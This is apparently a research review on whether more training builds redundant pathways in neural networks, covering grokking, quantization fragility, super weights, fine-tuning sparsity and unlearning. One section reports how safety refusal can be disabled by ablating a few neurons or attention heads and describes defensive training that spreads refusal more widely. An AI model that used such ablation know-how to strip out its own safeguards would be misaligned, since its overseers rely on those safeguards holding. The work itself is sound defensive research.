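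Matveev and colleagues varied the network's size but not its training time, so they did not test whether more training creates surplus. But their result is another reason not to infer redundancy from the size of a ticket. Retraining lets the surviving weights make up for lost ones, so success after retraining doesn't show whether a pathway was already sufficient or had to become stronger.

### Grokking: a better solution with fewer parts

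Some networks come to depend on fewer components as they learn a task better. This can happen during grokking, the late and often abrupt jump from memorizing to generalizing.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. It soon answered all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%.

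At various points in training, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and recorded how few neurons could reproduce all the network's predictions. That number fell by orders of magnitude at the jump. The final subnetwork had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly just before the jump, while those of most other neurons shrank toward zero.

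The remaining neurons then agreed less with the full network's predictions on new examples. This is evidence against a full spare copy among them, since a copy would have agreed with the network once its predictions were right. The drop doesn't mean that the remaining neurons had lost the rule, because the full network's predictions on such examples were no better than chance before the jump.

The small subnetwork may not have contained any spares either. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that the eight-neuron solutions assign one neuron to each. Removing a neuron would then leave the network without an answer for one of the eight combinations. They inferred this from the number of neurons and did not ablate the neurons one by one.

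This result seriously challenges the hypothesis. The network had trained longer and had replaced memorized answers with a general rule, so it had learned the task better in two senses, yet it depended on fewer neurons. That doesn't necessarily mean it had less redundancy, since the earlier, dense solution may have needed nearly all of its neurons. But the hypothesis predicts that spare copies should appear as learning improves, and the network shows no sign of them.

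Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay, which keeps reducing weights after the training error has almost vanished. Doimo and colleagues found that clones formed in their image classifiers only with weight decay. Weight decay can therefore accompany either more copies or fewer active neurons, depending on the network and the task.

Minegishi and colleagues connected grokking to lottery tickets by training networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. They took tickets from networks that had already learned the rule, reset them to their starting weights and retrained them. Accuracy on new problems then rose nearly as soon as accuracy on the training problems, so the long delay seen in grokking almost disappeared. Tickets taken before the original network had learned the rule did not generalize fully.

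Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the particular pattern of connections matters, because neither small weights nor sparsity alone explained the improvement. Full networks whose starting weights had the same overall size as the tickets' did not generalize sooner, and neither did equally sparse networks from other pruning methods. The delay before generalization was shortest with 70% of the weights removed, and tickets with 90% removed could not generalize. The network needed only a minority of its weights to generalize, but this experiment did not test whether that minority contained spare copies of the skill.

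It is unclear how much findings about grokking apply to large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking usually occurs on small algorithmic datasets, and that as of 2025, attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. On other kinds of data, researchers have mostly produced it by making the starting weights unusually large. The parity network is therefore a likely counterexample to the hypothesis as a general rule, but it is weak evidence about how language models store well-learned behaviors.

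## Can longer training make a network more fragile?

As a network trains, it can come to depend on fewer parts, as in grokking, and it can also become easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the second effect in language models by slightly disturbing all the weights, without ablating any components.

### Progressive sensitivity

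Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise to the weights, keeping the spread of the noise the same however long a model had trained. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. They call this progressive sensitivity.

The undamaged models kept improving with more text, but the damage from noise also grew. At first the improvement was larger than the growth in damage, so a longer-trained model was still better after the noise. Beyond a certain number of tokens, the damage grew faster than the improvement, and further training made the noisy model worse. Perplexity after the noise therefore fell and then rose. With stronger noise, it started rising earlier in training.

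At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning also harmed a model's predictions of web text more the longer its original training had lasted. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each new task. In four of six tasks, longer original training still eventually led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning, and in two it led to worse performance on the new task itself.

They also fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. They didn't see this drop in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect on full-sized models was modest and didn't appear in all of them.

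Their theoretical explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also gives the noise more weights to disturb. If d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise, the error of the noisy network changes by about

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.3. Learning a feature of strength 1 changes the noisy network's error by −0.7, and learning one of strength 0.5 changes it by −0.1. Learning one of strength 0.2 changes it by +0.02, so from then on training increases the noisy network's error. The total damage from noise grows because the noise now damages a third feature too, not because the first two have become more fragile.

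### Rounding the weights

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, makes a model cheaper to run and disturbs nearly all its weights. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded their weights. The rise in prediction error fitted the formula

damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c),

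where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar, so the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Doubling both the model and its training text would change the damage little, but doubling the text alone would increase it. When the ratio was high enough, further training made the rounded model worse.

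Kumar and colleagues suggest that training a model on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same disturbance destroys more. Many slightly different sets of weights would serve a briefly trained network equally well, and longer training would reduce that number. This would count against the hypothesis, because new material would fill capacity that might have held spare copies. Doimo and colleagues did not find clones in networks trained on ImageNet, which fits this idea. But Kumar and colleagues offered it only as an intuition, and their formula does not depend on it.

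### The learning rate as the culprit

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping reply in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) that these experiments did not separate the effects of training length and learning rate. They measured rounding damage in checkpoints from six open training projects, covering models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for at least 10 trillion tokens before the rate came down. Its rounding damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and increased sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

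They saw the same thing in models they trained themselves. Once the learning rate had come down, rounding did similar damage to 160-million-parameter models trained on anywhere from about 10 to 100 billion tokens of text. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison with two learning-rate schedules. With a cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of text, as before. When they held the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage did not grow in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model. The amount of text may therefore still matter, at least in the smaller model.

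Springer and colleagues' small models have the same problem. Each run lowered the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, so longer runs spent longer at every low rate. The longest run processed 32 times as much text at low rates as the shortest, even though both ended at the same rate.

A falling learning rate could make a model more fragile by letting it settle into sharper solutions. In plain gradient descent, cutting the learning rate η to a tenth raises the 2/η limit on sharpness tenfold. If the curvature in the direction of a small weight change also grows tenfold, the same change does about ten times the damage. Language models are trained with more complicated methods, so the limit is only a rough guide for them.

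In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) extended this account to fine-tuning. They estimated sharpness by how much random noise in the weights changed a model's predictions. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers find the timing convincing but say they can't strictly claim causation.

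Some later training made SmolLM3 less fragile. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding did less harm after a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, more after a stage of reasoning practice, and less again after two stages of fine-tuning. The total amount of training doesn't easily explain this pattern.

### Training for flatter solutions

If sharpness causes the damage, reducing it directly should help. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization, first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This trains the network to do well even when its weights are slightly off, but each step takes roughly twice as much computation.

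Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code after training them on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning raised the error on the original text by 0.5 after ordinary training, but by only 0.1 after sharpness-aware training. They compared the two models at equal performance on code, so the difference was not due to the sharpness-aware model learning less code. At the largest amounts of training, rounding to four bits also did two to three times less damage to the sharpness-aware models, and they tolerated random noise better.

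They then used the method for the last 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. Compared with the usual final stage, this reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics collections, and by 35% after instruction tuning. It didn't help after fine-tuning on music data. The drop in benchmark performance from four-bit rounding was 40% smaller. Before fine-tuning or rounding, the model scored 42.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary version.

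Higher learning rates and a shorter final decay also helped the small models, even when they made the undamaged model worse. This supports the view that fragility depends heavily on how a model is trained. Training length still had some effect, because even under sharpness-aware training, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning increased with the number of tokens, though more slowly.

### Damage to every pathway at once

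A network can be redundant under ablation and still be sensitive to weight noise, because an ablation removes one component and leaves the alternatives intact, while noise and rounding disturb all the pathways at once.

In the toy model of parallel pathways, extra pathways always help against ablation, but they help against noise only when each pathway has more than two weights. Suppose four equal pathways together supply an output of 1, and each pathway's contribution is the product of its weights. Ablating one pathway removes a quarter of the output, whereas ablating a lone pathway would remove all of it. The effect of adding small, independent noise of the same size to every weight depends on the pathways' length. If each pathway is a single weight, the average squared error is four times that of a lone pathway of the same length, because there are four weights to disturb. With two weights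 per pathway, the error is the same as for a lone pathway, and with three it is 37% lower.

Damage to something that all the pathways share is worse still, because no number of extra routes can make up for it.

The two kinds of robustness may move in opposite directions during the same phase of training. In Doimo and colleagues' image classifier, subsets of neurons kept getting better at the task late in training, while the learning rate was falling. In language models, sensitivity to weight changes rises during that phase. The networks are too different for a firm conclusion. A better test would compare checkpoints of one model from just before and just after the learning rate falls, measuring noise damage and the minimal joint cut for the same behaviors, with matched margins.

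The sharpness-aware models are also worth searching for backups. In Kim and Lee's simple networks, spreading the work over several pathways made the solution less sharp, so training for low sharpness could plausibly build parallel pathways. But solutions without parallel pathways can be flat too, and Watts and colleagues measured curvature and error, not pathways.

### What an average hides

Almost all these measurements are averages over a large body of text, which mixes behaviors the model has practiced constantly with others it has barely learned. So the average can get worse even while every well-practiced behavior becomes more robust.

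Progressive sensitivity could arise even if the hypothesis were true. Suppose common patterns make up 90% of the text and rare ones 10%. Early in training, the model has learned only the common patterns, and noise raises its error on them by 0.10. The noise does not raise its error on the rare patterns, so the average damage is 0.09. Later, backups have halved the damage on common patterns to 0.05, but the model has also learned the rare patterns, and the same noise raises its error on those by 1. The average damage is now 0.045 + 0.1, or 0.145.

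SmolLM3 may have been learning fragile details just when its sensitivity rose, since its prediction error fell as the learning rate came down. However, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared models with similar prediction error and found that those trained at higher learning rates lost less from rounding. How much the models had learned cannot easily explain that difference, although models with the same average error could still have learned different things.

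Few measurements break results down by frequency, and they do not agree. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small language models could still use rare words after very heavy rounding but could no longer define them. It suggests that rare words have "the fewest redundant supports", which is close to the hypothesis. But this is an interpretation of the damage, and the models may have had smaller margins on definitions of rare words before rounding.

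Wu and colleagues found that mild compression, such as rounding to four bits, preserved rare and common facts at similar rates, while harsher methods did proportionally less harm to rare facts on one test. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, is closely related to Llama-3-8B, which trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Long training therefore does not seem to have made Llama-3.1-8B's rare facts especially vulnerable to mild rounding.

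*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) also found that rounding reduced factual recall only moderately. Smaller models in each family generally lost more, as Kumar and colleagues' formula would predict if all the models in a family were trained on similar amounts of text. Rounding occasionally improved recall.

Average error can also hide differences in learning. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training with four-bit numbers slows the learning of rare facts, but this finding doesn't show how well those facts survive later damage. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to apply the same noise to successive checkpoints and measure the damage to frequently and rarely practiced behaviors separately. They should include only behaviors the model had already mastered at the first checkpoint, so that newly learned ones don't raise the average.

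### Super weights

Damage to just a few weights can make a network useless. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a single weight in Llama-7B, out of about 7 billion, whose removal made the model produce gibberish. They call it a super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
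| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The weight is in an early MLP block. It amplifies an already large signal into an enormous activation, which persists through the later layers. This activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Among other effects, it lowers the scores of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation alone recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also has other effects.

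Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list. Simple rounding worked much better when they kept these weights and activations at full precision. Some of the damage from rounding may therefore come from a few shared weights rather than from small errors everywhere.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The damaged model could evidently still rank four given answers fairly well, even though it could no longer predict ordinary text.

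Subramanian and colleagues also removed weights chosen for their size from five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal. But size is a poor guide to super weights, since some harmless weights in Llama-7B were larger than the super weight, so the other models might contain super weights that this search missed.

Super weights are a serious problem for any simple version of the hypothesis. A language model gets more practice at predicting ordinary text than at anything else, yet removing one weight can destroy that ability. If individual weights count as components, the minimal joint cut for this behavior is one. A particular fact or skill may also have many pathways that all depend on this weight.

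The super weight is probably not a pathway for any particular behavior, though, because the activation it creates is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the prompt's content. In this way it resembles the nearly constant signal that Yavuz found behind answers about capital cities. The model could have many alternative routes for information about the prompt and still fail without this constant activation. Super weights therefore show that constant practice doesn't protect a behavior against every small failure, but they don't show whether practice adds parallel pathways downstream.

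The network's design may affect whether such weak points form. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP subnetworks. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several of these models. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he removed the candidate weights. Wesel suggests that the other models' training methods spread work more evenly across the experts, but he did not train models to test this.

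A network with no single essential weight might still have an essential expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models contain a very small number of pivotal experts. In Qwen3-MoE, the three experts with super weights are the same ones that other researchers had already found to be essential. Spreading the work over more weights may therefore keep a network from depending on any single weight, but still leave it dependent on a few larger components.

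## Do behaviors added by fine-tuning rest on fewer components?

Fine-tuning can help test whether redundancy grows with the amount of training, because it adds behaviors with far less training than a network's older abilities received. A language model may process trillions of tokens in pretraining, its first stage of training on general text, and then learn a new behavior from a few thousand examples. If redundancy does grow with training, the new behavior should depend on fewer components than the old ones. But fine-tuning also comes last, usually covers a narrower range of data and uses a much lower learning rate, so the amount of training is only one of several possible causes of any difference.

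### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers whose pretrained skills they knew. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often the letter a, b or c occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's.

They varied how much the model had practiced counting b's before fine-tuning by making b the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting problems in pretraining. They also added a shortcut to some or all of the fine-tuning strings by making b occur exactly once more than a, so a model that could count a's could get the answer by adding one to that count.

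Models with little earlier training on b learned the shortcut. They did well on new strings only if the shortcut still worked, and they became much worse at counting a's, as if fine-tuning had erased that skill. Jain and colleagues then looked for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting a's. After fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates, removing just 5–15 neurons revived the old skill and reduced accuracy on the new task.

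They call this kind of addition a wrapper, meaning a small, localized change to what the network does with an existing skill. The model still counted a's, and the wrapper turned that count into an answer about b's. A linear formula fitted to the model's internal activity could still recover the number of a's.

Wrappers formed when the old skill was only "weakly relevant", meaning it helped on the fine-tuning examples but not on the task in general. Models trained more on b before fine-tuning learned to count b's properly, as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the count of a's remained easy to recover in every condition. At a tenth, it became harder to recover when the old skill was weakly relevant.

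The range of 5–15 neurons is an upper bound on the wrapper's minimal joint cut, the smallest set of neurons that disables it when removed together. The wrapper may contain spare neurons, so losing one neuron wouldn't necessarily disable it. Comparing it with the pretrained skill would also require finding how many neurons must be removed before the model can no longer count a's. Adding one to a number is a simple operation that might take only a few neurons, however long the model was trained on it.

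### How many weights change

Researchers have more often measured how much fine-tuning changes a large language model's weights than how many components the new behavior depends on. How much the weights change varies with the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Preference training, a related group of methods, uses pairs of better and worse answers.

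In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after each kind of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and preference training, ten public models | 68.5–96.0% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6–15% |
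| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 69–91% |
| Preference training on answers unlike the model's own | 7–8% |

The last two rows suggest that the data matter more than the method. Training changes fewer weights when the answers are close to what the model would already have written. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got nearly the same models, with equal or better test scores. Training those weights was enough to learn the behavior, as with a winning ticket, though here the rest of the network stayed in place.

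Part of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Models commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, the smallest change it can record is about 0.00004. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026). Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% were unchanged afterwards in the 16-bit copy that the model runs on.

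Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count adapted to the 16-bit format and still found a large difference between the two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Reinforcement learning seems to change weights less, but it doesn't leave most of the network untouched.

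The share of weights that reinforcement learning changes also grows as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026). In a run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share fell and then leveled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for over 20 times as many steps, had 86% of its weights unchanged.

### Why a small change need not mean a thin mechanism

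The number of weights changed is a poor guide to how many components a behavior depends on. In an extreme case, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) improved a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%, although the starting score is uncertain because another comparison in the paper reports 88.2%. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30% to 54.5%.

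Thirteen numbers can't hold a new method for solving mathematics problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The training changed more than 13 weights, because each number controlled the strength of a fixed pattern of changes and many weight matrices shared the same numbers. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitating an answer requires a model to store irrelevant details of the answer's wording, while a reward carries less information but a larger share of it concerns the task.

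A toy example shows how a tiny change can produce a redundant behavior. Suppose four components each add 0.5 to the right answer's score, for a total of 2.0, and the best wrong answer wins with 2.1. Fine-tuning then adds one learned number, shared by all four components, that multiplies their contributions by 1.5. The right answer now scores 3.0 and wins. It still wins with 2.25 if one component fails, but loses with 1.5 if two fail, so the minimal joint cut is two.

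If the same number instead belongs to a single earlier component that amplifies the other four, removing that component returns the score to 2.0 and ends the behavior. The cut is then one component, although the other four are as redundant as before. Jain and colleagues' wrapper is more like the second arrangement, because removing a small group of neurons exposed an intact older skill. Morris and colleagues did not ablate components, so their result fits either arrangement.

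Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model use more of its connections. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training on mathematics. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed while a model solved problems that both models in the pair could solve.

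In the three pairs that used reinforcement learning on freshly written answers, connections generally contributed more on average, and the contributions were spread more evenly. In one comparison, the average contribution rose by 13%. The fourth pair, which used preference training, showed no consistent rise.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater redundancy, but they didn't test that by removing connections, and a longer chain would explain the increase as well as additional spares would.

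### Spreading a behavior on purpose

Several studies have found that safety-trained behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, depends on a small share of a model's parameters. This fits the hypothesis that better-learned behaviors are more redundant, since safety training is brief compared with pretraining, but it does not show that the brevity causes the dependence. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to change this dependence deliberately, whereas most research on redundancy only observes what training produces.

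Their method alternates between switching off neurons and retraining, to make other parts of the network learn refusal while the original parts are unavailable. They first identify the neurons on which refusal seems to depend most, freeze them, and switch off the most important ones. They then train the damaged model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, switch off the next group, and continue until the whole original set is off. Finally, they restore all the neurons.

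They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they searched again for the neurons that refusal now depended on and removed them. A score of 0 means the damaged model refused a harmful request or gave no useful help with it, and 1 means it helped fully. The score for each request is the worst result from any round.

| Model | Original model | After the new training | After the new training, with three times as many rounds of removal |
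|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The improvement extended to two other kinds of internal damage that the training had not used. Averaged over the two, the scores fell from 0.65–0.79 to 0.04–0.33. The models refused at most 4% of a set of harmless requests that contained alarming words, so they were not simply refusing everything. Their scores on most tests of general ability changed little.

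Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran controls on Gemma-2-2B to test whether training on more examples of safe behavior was enough by itself. The same training without any removal lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and removing randomly chosen neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. Removing all the important neurons at the start gave 0.38, and removing them gradually gave 0.23. Extra training therefore accounts for about two fifths of the improvement seen with gradual removal, and most of the rest depended on disabling the important neurons.

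This is some of the best evidence that training can make a behavior less dependent on particular components. It is less clear that the model gained a second pathway. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge they did not directly measure how widely the behavior had spread, and the training may simply have made the model favor refusal by a larger margin.

This explanation is plausible because the models also became better at resisting misleadingly worded requests, although the training included no such examples. Across ten kinds of rewording, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. A larger margin would help against both damage and misleading wording, though spare pathways might too if a misleading request affects only some of them.

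To separate the two explanations, one could measure how much of the finished model's margin for refusal remains after removing only the original neurons, only the newly important ones, or both. Late in training the model had to refuse without the original neurons, but that doesn't establish that those neurons could still produce refusals on their own, because the rest of the network had changed.

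*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to spread refusal across more attention heads. The researchers fine-tuned four models on responses to 256 harmful requests, randomly disabling half of the heads at each step, but kept every head active for ordinary requests. Afterwards, safe behavior declined much more gradually as they removed heads, and general abilities changed little.

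We would expect this from dropout, which rewards a network for having backup components. However, Huang and colleagues compared the results with the original models, which had not had the extra training. A model fine-tuned on the same responses with all its heads active would show how much of the gain came from dropout. The controls on Gemma suggest that extra training alone could account for some of it.

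### Small dose, late timing or narrow data?

A fine-tuned behavior could rest on few components for reasons other than a small amount of training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko spread refusal more widely with only 1,000 preference pairs, plus 1,000 examples meant to preserve the model's other behavior. Their control without removal used the same data at the same late stage and left refusal much easier to disable. A behavior can therefore become less concentrated even when the additional training is brief and comes late. However, the models had already learned to refuse in earlier safety training, so the 1,000 pairs were not their only training in refusal.

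Training longer on the same data did not steadily help either. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.45 after one pass through the data and 0.32 after four, both worse than the 0.23 from the standard training length.

Jain and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that narrow data matters. Fine-tuning always came after pretraining, but the outcome changed with the share of strings that contained the shortcut. Gradient starvation probably explains this, because when the shortcut works on every string, the model has little error left to learn from and so little reason to learn to count b's. The amount of earlier practice also mattered, since the models that ignored the shortcut had practiced counting b's more often in pretraining.

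Zhang and colleagues also point to the breadth of the data, arguing that reinforcement learning engages more connections because the model keeps writing new and varied solutions, while preference training uses a more fixed set. They report that changing the randomness of the model's answers during training had effects consistent with this. But their preference-trained pair also differed from the other three pairs in its starting model and data, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

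None of these experiments varied timing while holding everything else constant. Late training usually uses a low learning rate, which could matter more than the timing. In Kim and Lee's simple networks, large steps spread the computation over several pathways, while small steps left it in one. In Jain and colleagues' models, the lower rate preserved more of the old computation underneath the new behavior.

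Researchers could test this directly by teaching copies of a language model an invented rule, such as how to form the plurals of made-up nouns. Different copies would see 1,000 or 100,000 examples, in one sentence pattern or many, either mixed throughout pretraining or added at the end. The copies taught the rule at the end would train at a low or high learning rate. Researchers would then match the copies' margins and search each copy for the smallest set of components whose removal stops it from following the rule.

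If the number of examples matters, the copies trained on 100,000 examples should need more removals even when every example uses the same sentence pattern. If narrow data are responsible, varied sentences should increase the number of removals needed at both dataset sizes. If late learning produces a mechanism with few components only at the low learning rate, the learning rate is a better explanation than the timing. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test whether a rule spread across more components would also survive further training.

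## Can redundancy show which dispositions will resist further training?

A disposition is durable, or entrenched, if it withstands a lot of further training or comes back easily afterwards. A behavior can do one without the other. For example, it might disappear after 200 training examples and return after 20. If redundancy predicted durability, researchers could count pathways to tell in advance how hard an unwanted disposition will be to remove permanently. But they have rarely measured both in the same model, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that the two are correlated.

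### Why surviving ablation is different from surviving training

Unlike ablation, training against a behavior weakens all its active pathways at once. The toy model of parallel pathways shows how much extra copies then help. Suppose that n equal pathways are each a product of L equal weights and together supply an output w. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights in its pathway, which is (w/n)^(1−1/L). Changing the weight then affects the output by the same factor again, so each of the nL weights contributes the square of that factor. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the output therefore changes at a rate proportional to

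n·L·(w/n)^(2−2/L) = L · w^(2−2/L) · n^(2/L−1).

The last factor gives the effect of extra copies. In Kim and Lee's networks, copies change the sharpness of a solution by the same factor, so flat solutions are slow to unlearn in this model. That fits Watts and colleagues' finding that training for flatter solutions reduced forgetting.

The training method matters too. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, note that Adam, a widely used method, makes each update about the same size however large the gradient is. In the toy model, every weight then shrinks at the same speed, and the output changes at a rate proportional to L · w^(1−1/L) · n^(1/L). Going from one copy to four has these effects:

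| Weights per pathway | Removal by plain gradient descent | Removal by Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times faster | 4 times faster |
| 2 | No difference | 2 times faster |
| 3 | 1.6 times slower | 1.6 times faster |
| 4 | 2 times slower | 1.4 times faster |

With Adam, extra copies never slow removal. Dividing the output among four pathways makes each weight start smaller, so it reaches zero sooner. The four pathways are still more robust to ablation at every depth.

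Full backups, each able to supply the whole output alone, resist further training little better. If the push against the behavior is constant, training weakens each backup as fast as it would a lone pathway. Four backups make the behavior last longer only by giving it a larger margin, since their combined output starts at four times what is needed.

An inactive backup is more promising. In the formula that Gong and colleagues used, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the strength of the main pathway and b is the strength of the backup. The gradient on b is proportional to 1 − q, which is zero while the main pathway is intact (q = 1). Training therefore starts by weakening only the main pathway, and the backup compensates for part of that weakening. If b starts at 0.8 and training pushes the output down with constant force, the output takes 2.3 times as long to reach zero as it would without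 a backup.

However, training eventually changes the backup as well, because its gradient grows as q falls. The backup can still survive intact if something else suppresses the behavior first, such as a new component that blocks the output of both pathways. The training error is then small, so little gradient is left to change either pathway. The behavior no longer appears in the output, but the pathways remain and could produce it again.

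### Frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Unlearning experiments, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, give the clearest evidence that the amount of training affects durability. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. By the end of training, the models scored around 80% on questions about these people, whether their biographies had appeared often or rarely.

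The researchers then trained the models to stop answering questions about one detail, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, the score on these questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to complete, the model retained about 20 points more of the supposedly forgotten information for the frequent people. The gap between answering and completing was even wider in larger models.

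Krishnan and colleagues found the same frequency effect in OLMo-7B, using real facts such as capital cities and book authors. The frequent facts occurred at least 100 times as often as the rare ones in the training text. In some cases the model stopped giving a frequent fact as an answer but still recognized it as true almost as reliably as before.

The exception was training the small models to reply "I don't know", which left the biography score at 98% or higher for both frequent and rare people. This training seems to have changed only how the models responded to questions, so frequency made no difference to what the models retained.

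These experiments show that practice can make knowledge harder to remove, but they didn't measure redundancy. The frequent facts may simply have had larger margins. The frequent biographies also came in more varied wordings, because the researchers drew a new template for each repetition. That variety might have created more routes to each fact or strengthened a single route that works for many wordings.

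*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it compares the circuits behind examples that are easy and hard to unlearn. It reports that the easy examples used compact circuits with many connections in common, while the hard ones used more varied and diffuse circuits, especially in the later layers. The difference in how often the connections appeared was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

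This would be expected if redundancy made knowledge durable, but a diffuse circuit isn't necessarily redundant, since it could be a distributed code in which every part is necessary. The connections were also counted across many examples. If each hard example depended on its own chain of connections with no backup, the group would still use many different connections. The paper attributes the difficulty partly to damage to other behavior, and that damage would arise from shared components whether or not they had backups.

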